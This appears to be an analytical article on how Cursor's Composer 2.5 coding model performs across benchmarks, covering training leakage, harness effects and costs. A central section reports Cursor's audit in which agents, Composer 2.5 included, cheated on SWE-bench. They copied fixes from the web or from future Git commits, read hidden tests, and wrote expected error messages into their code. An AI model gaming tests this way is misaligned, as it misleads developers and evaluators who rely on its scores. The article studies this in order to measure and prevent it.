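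A private test can also leak into training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says an old copy of the Cursor codebase accidentally got into the training data for that model, the first Cursor trained with SpaceXAI. Cursor said this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench and left out the model's score. Cursor has reported no such accident for Composer 2.5.

### A 35-point gain on one test

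*Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, reported the first detailed outside test two days after the release. The model scored 62 on an index that averages three coding tests. Opus 4.7 scored 66 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each at a high effort setting and in its own maker's harness. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the three scores as 63, 67 and 65. The differences are probably due to rounding or a small update, since Amplifying, which tracks coding tools, recorded a score of 62.9 for Composer in June.

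The difference in cost was much larger. Composer 2.5 cost $0.07 per task, or $0.44 in the faster version that Cursor uses by default. Opus cost $4.10 and GPT-5.5 cost $4.82. No other agent that scored above 60 was as cheap.

Composer 2 had scored 48 on the same index, so this is also independent evidence of improvement. Most of it came from one test:

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
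| SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA (fixing and extending code) | 12% | 47% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64% | 66% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about a codebase) | 69% | 72% |

Without the first row, Composer's average would have risen from 66.5 to 69. Artificial Analysis measured a gain of 2 points on Terminal-Bench, while Cursor reported 7.6.

The first row uses hard tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a public benchmark built from past changes to real projects. The score rose from 12% to 47% in two months. This large jump could reflect Cursor's harder training tasks, many of which required substantial changes to a codebase. But SWE-bench Pro had a serious flaw. Artificial Analysis dropped its version of the benchmark from the index in June and added checks for cheating in August.

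### Cursor's audit of its own benchmark scores

In mid-2026, Jain published Cursor's investigation of the flaw. SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that someone has already fixed, so the fix is usually on the internet and sometimes in the copy of the project that the agent receives. An agent with a terminal can find and copy it.

Cursor had another agent read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 57% of them, Opus had found the accepted change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had searched the project's Git history for the future commit that fixed the bug. In 63% of the attempts that passed, Opus had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

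Composer 2.5 did this too. In one attempt, it found the commit with the fix, displayed the changes, and ran a Git command that applies an existing commit to the current code. In other cases, one agent found a webpage with the hidden tests and the reference solution, and another obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message directly into its code.

Agents sometimes start looking for the answer only partway through a task. One task came from a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and searched for the solution.

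Cursor then built a strict harness that blocks both routes. Before the agent starts, the harness replaces the Git history with a single commit. It restores the real history only for scoring. It also blocks internet access, except to a list of sites from which the agent may install software packages.

| Test and model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
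| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Composer's score on SWE-bench Pro fell by more than a quarter, the largest drop Cursor found for any model. Jain writes that this is one reason Cursor doesn't treat the standard score as reliable. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor compared 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Composer 2.5 came ninth in the standard harness and last in the strict one.

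The strict harness also takes away legitimate help, such as online documentation, so some of the loss might be unrelated to cheating. This effect seems small, since Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either test under the same restrictions.

Opus 4.8 retrieved a fix in 63% of its successes, but it could solve most of those tasks by itself. If it had been unable to solve any of them, its score would have fallen from 87% to about 32%, rather than to 73%. Cursor hasn't published the share of Composer 2.5's successes that involved retrieval. We only have the drop in its score, which probably understates how often it retrieved a fix.

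The size of the losses also depends on the instructions. Telling a model to work without stopping led to more attempts to find the fix. And Cursor used older copies of the tests, from before the maintainers of SWE-bench removed future commits from the Git history.

Other groups had found the same leaks in SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in May that the company Datacurve had found Claude models reading the solution from the Git history. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes a similar fix in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It hides the history and blocks GitHub's web addresses, but CAIS warns that more powerful models may find other ways around it.

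### What this does to the comparison with Composer 2

Cursor hasn't published a strict score for Composer 2, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain on SWE-bench came from better programming rather than better searching.

If Composer 2 looked up fixes as successfully as Composer 2.5 and also lost 7.5 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, its strict score would be about 66%, more than 5 points behind Composer 2.5. But if Composer 2 rarely looked anything up, like Opus 4.6, it would keep nearly all of its 73.7% and lead Composer 2.5 by about 2 points.

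The second case is probably too pessimistic. It would mean Composer 2.5 had got slightly worse at fixing real bugs while gaining 11 points on CursorBench, where there are no fixes to look up. Still, some of the gain very likely came from searching, because the newer models in Cursor's audit generally lost more than the older ones, and Composer 2.5 had found ways to recover deleted code during training.

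The same doubt applies to the 35-point jump that Artificial Analysis measured, because its index had no check for this kind of cheating in May. Even if Composer 2.5 lost 20 points, it would still score above Composer 2's 12%, so some of the improvement on that test is very likely real, but how much is unknown.

This leaves CursorBench 3.1 as the best evidence that Composer 2.5 is better at programming than Composer 2. That is awkward, because CursorBench is a private test run by Cursor, which sells the model.

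### Tests that penalize copied answers

Cognition, which sells a competing coding agent, included Composer 2.5 in a table it published on 8 July with its own new model, SWE-1.7. Pan and colleagues reported these scores:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 46.5% | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.0% | 84.2% | 76.8% |
| SWE-1.7 | 42.3% | 81.5% | 77.8% |
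| Kimi K2.7 Code | 30.1% | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 25.6% | 76.0% | 71.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.5% | 81.0% | 74.5% |

FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark, tests whether an agent can write a change that the maintainers of a real project would accept. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, graders use a weighted list of criteria. A solution scores zero if it fails any essential criterion or if the agent consulted a source containing the answer.

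Composer 2.5 looks much weaker on FrontierCode than on the Artificial Analysis index. It was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on the index in May, and 17 points behind on FrontierCode. Part of the reason may be that passing tests isn't enough on FrontierCode. A working change may still be one no maintainer would want, because it is badly organized or breaks the project's conventions. Cursor rewarded good engineering practice in Composer 2's training, but the tests that check Composer's synthetic tasks can't measure most of it.

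Cognition had an interest in the result, since it designed the benchmark and its own model, SWE-1.7, finished far ahead of Composer. But it also reported that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored higher than SWE-1.7. Its figure for Composer 2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual is the same as Cursor's strict score, so Cognition may have copied it. If so, the Multilingual scores aren't a fair comparison, because Cognition's figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are higher than Cursor's strict scores for them.

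Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, adding several times the original compute. By July, Moonshot's newer open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, was roughly level with Composer 2.5, scoring higher on FrontierCode but lower on Terminal-Bench.

In an earlier security test, *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) gave agents programming tasks where the obvious solution can leave a security hole, and checked separately whether the code worked and whether it was secure. Composer 2.5 produced working code for 75.4% of the tasks but secure code for only 14.0%. The best security result was also low, at 24.0%, from GPT-5.5 in Cursor's harness. Compagna works for Endor Labs, which sells software security products.

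Those scores already exclude cheating, including the use of memorized fixes, which the strict harness can't prevent. Composer 2.5 had seven confirmed cases of cheating, compared with 28 for Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness. In 137 of the 182 confirmed cases across all the agents, the model had apparently memorized the official fix from its training data. Some answers reproduced comments hundreds of characters long, or the official number of a vulnerability that the task never mentioned. Cursor's strict SWE-bench scores could therefore still include some memorized fixes, for Composer and every other model.

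All of these scores measure Composer running in Cursor's harness, because the model wasn't available anywhere else when it launched. The harness can affect scores a great deal. When CAIS moved GPT-5.4 mini from a plain command line to OpenAI's own Codex harness, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 38.3% to 50.7%. Some of Composer's strength may come from training in the harness it runs in, as Cursor intended.

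### Long tasks, effort and communication

Cursor said Composer 2.5 was better at long tasks, better at matching its effort to the problem, and more pleasant to work with, but these scores hardly measure those qualities.

The most relevant test for long tasks is CursorBench 4.0, which added long problems in editing, investigation, managing jobs and working out what the user wants. Composer 2.5 scored 27.7%, which shows that it fails most of them. Cursor gives no score for Composer 2, so we can't tell from this test whether Composer 2.5 is better at long tasks.

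Composer 2.5 averaged 41 steps per task on this test, while Opus 5.5 at its highest setting averaged 185 and scored 57.8%. Stopping too early could explain some of Composer's failures but not all of them, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 also averaged 41 steps at its "high" setting and scored 47.8%.

The effort claim matters more for Composer than for most models. Most of its rivals let the user choose an effort level, but Composer 2.5 appears on the leaderboard with only one, so it has to set its own effort for each request. Cursor's announcement includes a chart of "effort curves". Such charts plot a model's score against the tokens or money it uses, and can show that a model is efficient on average. But a model that cut its effort equally on every task would also look more efficient, and it would do worse on hard problems. To show good calibration, Cursor would have to group tasks by difficulty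 and report how much effort Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 used on each group.

Cursor had better ways to measure communication than it used in the announcement. When it tested real-time RL on Composer 1.5, it counted how often users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages. The same count for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 would have been informative, even though users send such messages about bad code as well as bad explanations. CursorBench 3.2 also added problems on following instructions and advanced tool use, but Cursor hasn't published a comparison of Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on it.

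The customers quoted on Cursor's product page are predictably enthusiastic. The forum thread *Please release Composer 3 soon* is a little more informative, because the users there had months of experience and were free to complain. One called Composer 2.5 their everyday model, and another said it was more reliable for coding than the newer Grok 4.6. Users in the thread praised its speed and price at least as much as its manner. But people who ask for a new version are those who liked the current one, so the thread is little evidence of what other users thought.

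### Dividing the credit

Cursor added more training, harder tasks and new methods at the same time, so no test of the finished model could show how much each contributed.

Researchers separate causes like these with ablations, in which they train the model again with one change left out. Cursor has published results for two of the eight possible combinations of the three changes, the one with none of them and the one with all of them.

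The effects of the changes probably also depend on one another. Suppose Composer 2 scores 52% on some test. More training alone raises the score to 54%, because the model already solves most of its training tasks and has little left to learn from them. Harder tasks alone raise it to 55%, because the run ends before the model has learned much from them. Both together raise it to 61%. The extra training then adds 2 points with the old tasks and 6 with the harder ones, so there is no single correct value for its contribution. Adding textual feedback makes it even harder to divide the gain among the changes, since hints might help only when tasks are long enough for the final reward to miss individual mistakes.

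The pattern of gains has several possible explanations. Artificial Analysis found the biggest gain on tests with large code changes, which is where training on harder coding tasks should help most. But looking up fixes could produce the same pattern, and so could more training, because easier tests leave less room to improve.

Full ablations of a trillion-parameter model would be very expensive. Cursor could have run them on a smaller model, as Frans and colleagues did for the hints, although the division might be different at full size.

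### Grok 4.5 and the move into SpaceX

When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. On 8 July, less than two months later, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as trained alongside Cursor. This is very probably the model Cursor had announced, though Cursor didn't mention the earlier announcement or confirm the tenfold figure in its post on Grok 4.5.

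By then SpaceX was acquiring Cursor. In April, it had obtained the right either to buy the company for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their work together. According to Amplifying, it chose to buy, in an all-stock deal announced days after SpaceX's stock-market listing.

Cursor's account of Grok 4.5 confirms that the model's training also used RL on difficult problems in realistic environments. Cursor gives much the same reason as it did for Composer 2.5, which is that as models improve, "existing tasks stop teaching them anything new". It wanted problems that even the best models failed.

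Cursor made those problems differently for Grok 4.5. Engineers described a problem and how to check a solution, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. It presents this as one way it used its previous model to speed up work on the next. The problems also covered science and office work as well as software, whereas Composer 2.5 specialized in coding.

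Cursor doesn't mention textual feedback, feature deletion or Muon in connection with Grok 4.5. The announcement is short, so the omission is only weak evidence that Cursor stopped using them. Textual feedback would be easy to carry over because it needs no separate teacher model, and Cursor's researchers were still publishing on it in November.

### Composer 2.5 at the end of 2026

In May, Composer 2.5 was close to the best coding agents and far cheaper. Newer models have since overtaken it on both counts. These results are from CursorBench 4.0, as Cursor ran it in the autumn:

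| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, max | 57.8% | $13.43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 52.9% | $4.57 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 46.3% | $6.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, low | 44.9% | $0.60 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 42.3% | $0.32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, max | 36.8% | $0.39 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 30.9% | $0.08 |
| Composer 2.5 | 27.7% | $0.68 |

Composer 2.5 came 73rd of 81 entries, although many entries repeat a model at a different setting. Eleven entries scored higher and cost less. Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 did slightly better even at its lowest setting, for about an eighth of the price. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) treats version 4.0 as superseded, so the ranking may have changed again since November.

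Other tests gave similar results. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported scores on FrontierCode 1.1 of 50.0% for its newest model, SWE-2, and 48.0% for Grok 4.6, nearly twice Composer 2.5's score in July. SWE-2 was built on Kimi K3, a later model in the family Cursor had started from, and K3 scored 44.2% before Cognition trained it. Much of Composer's disadvantage by then probably came from its older base model.

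The original comparison with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 is hard to repeat on current tests. Artificial Analysis has replaced or revised every test in its index since May. Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaves out tasks that all the latest models solved every time, so its scores aren't comparable with Composer's 69.3% on the earlier version.

Composer 2.5 was still on sale after Cursor became Grok Build, and it remained the cheap option among the company's own models. Grok 4.7 at its lowest setting scored 33.1% on CursorBench 4.0 but cost more than twice as much per task as Composer 2.5. Some users feared that Grok would replace the Composer line. A Cursor employee replied on the company's forum that the company still planned to release new models of Composer's size, but didn't say when, or whether the next one would be called Composer 3.
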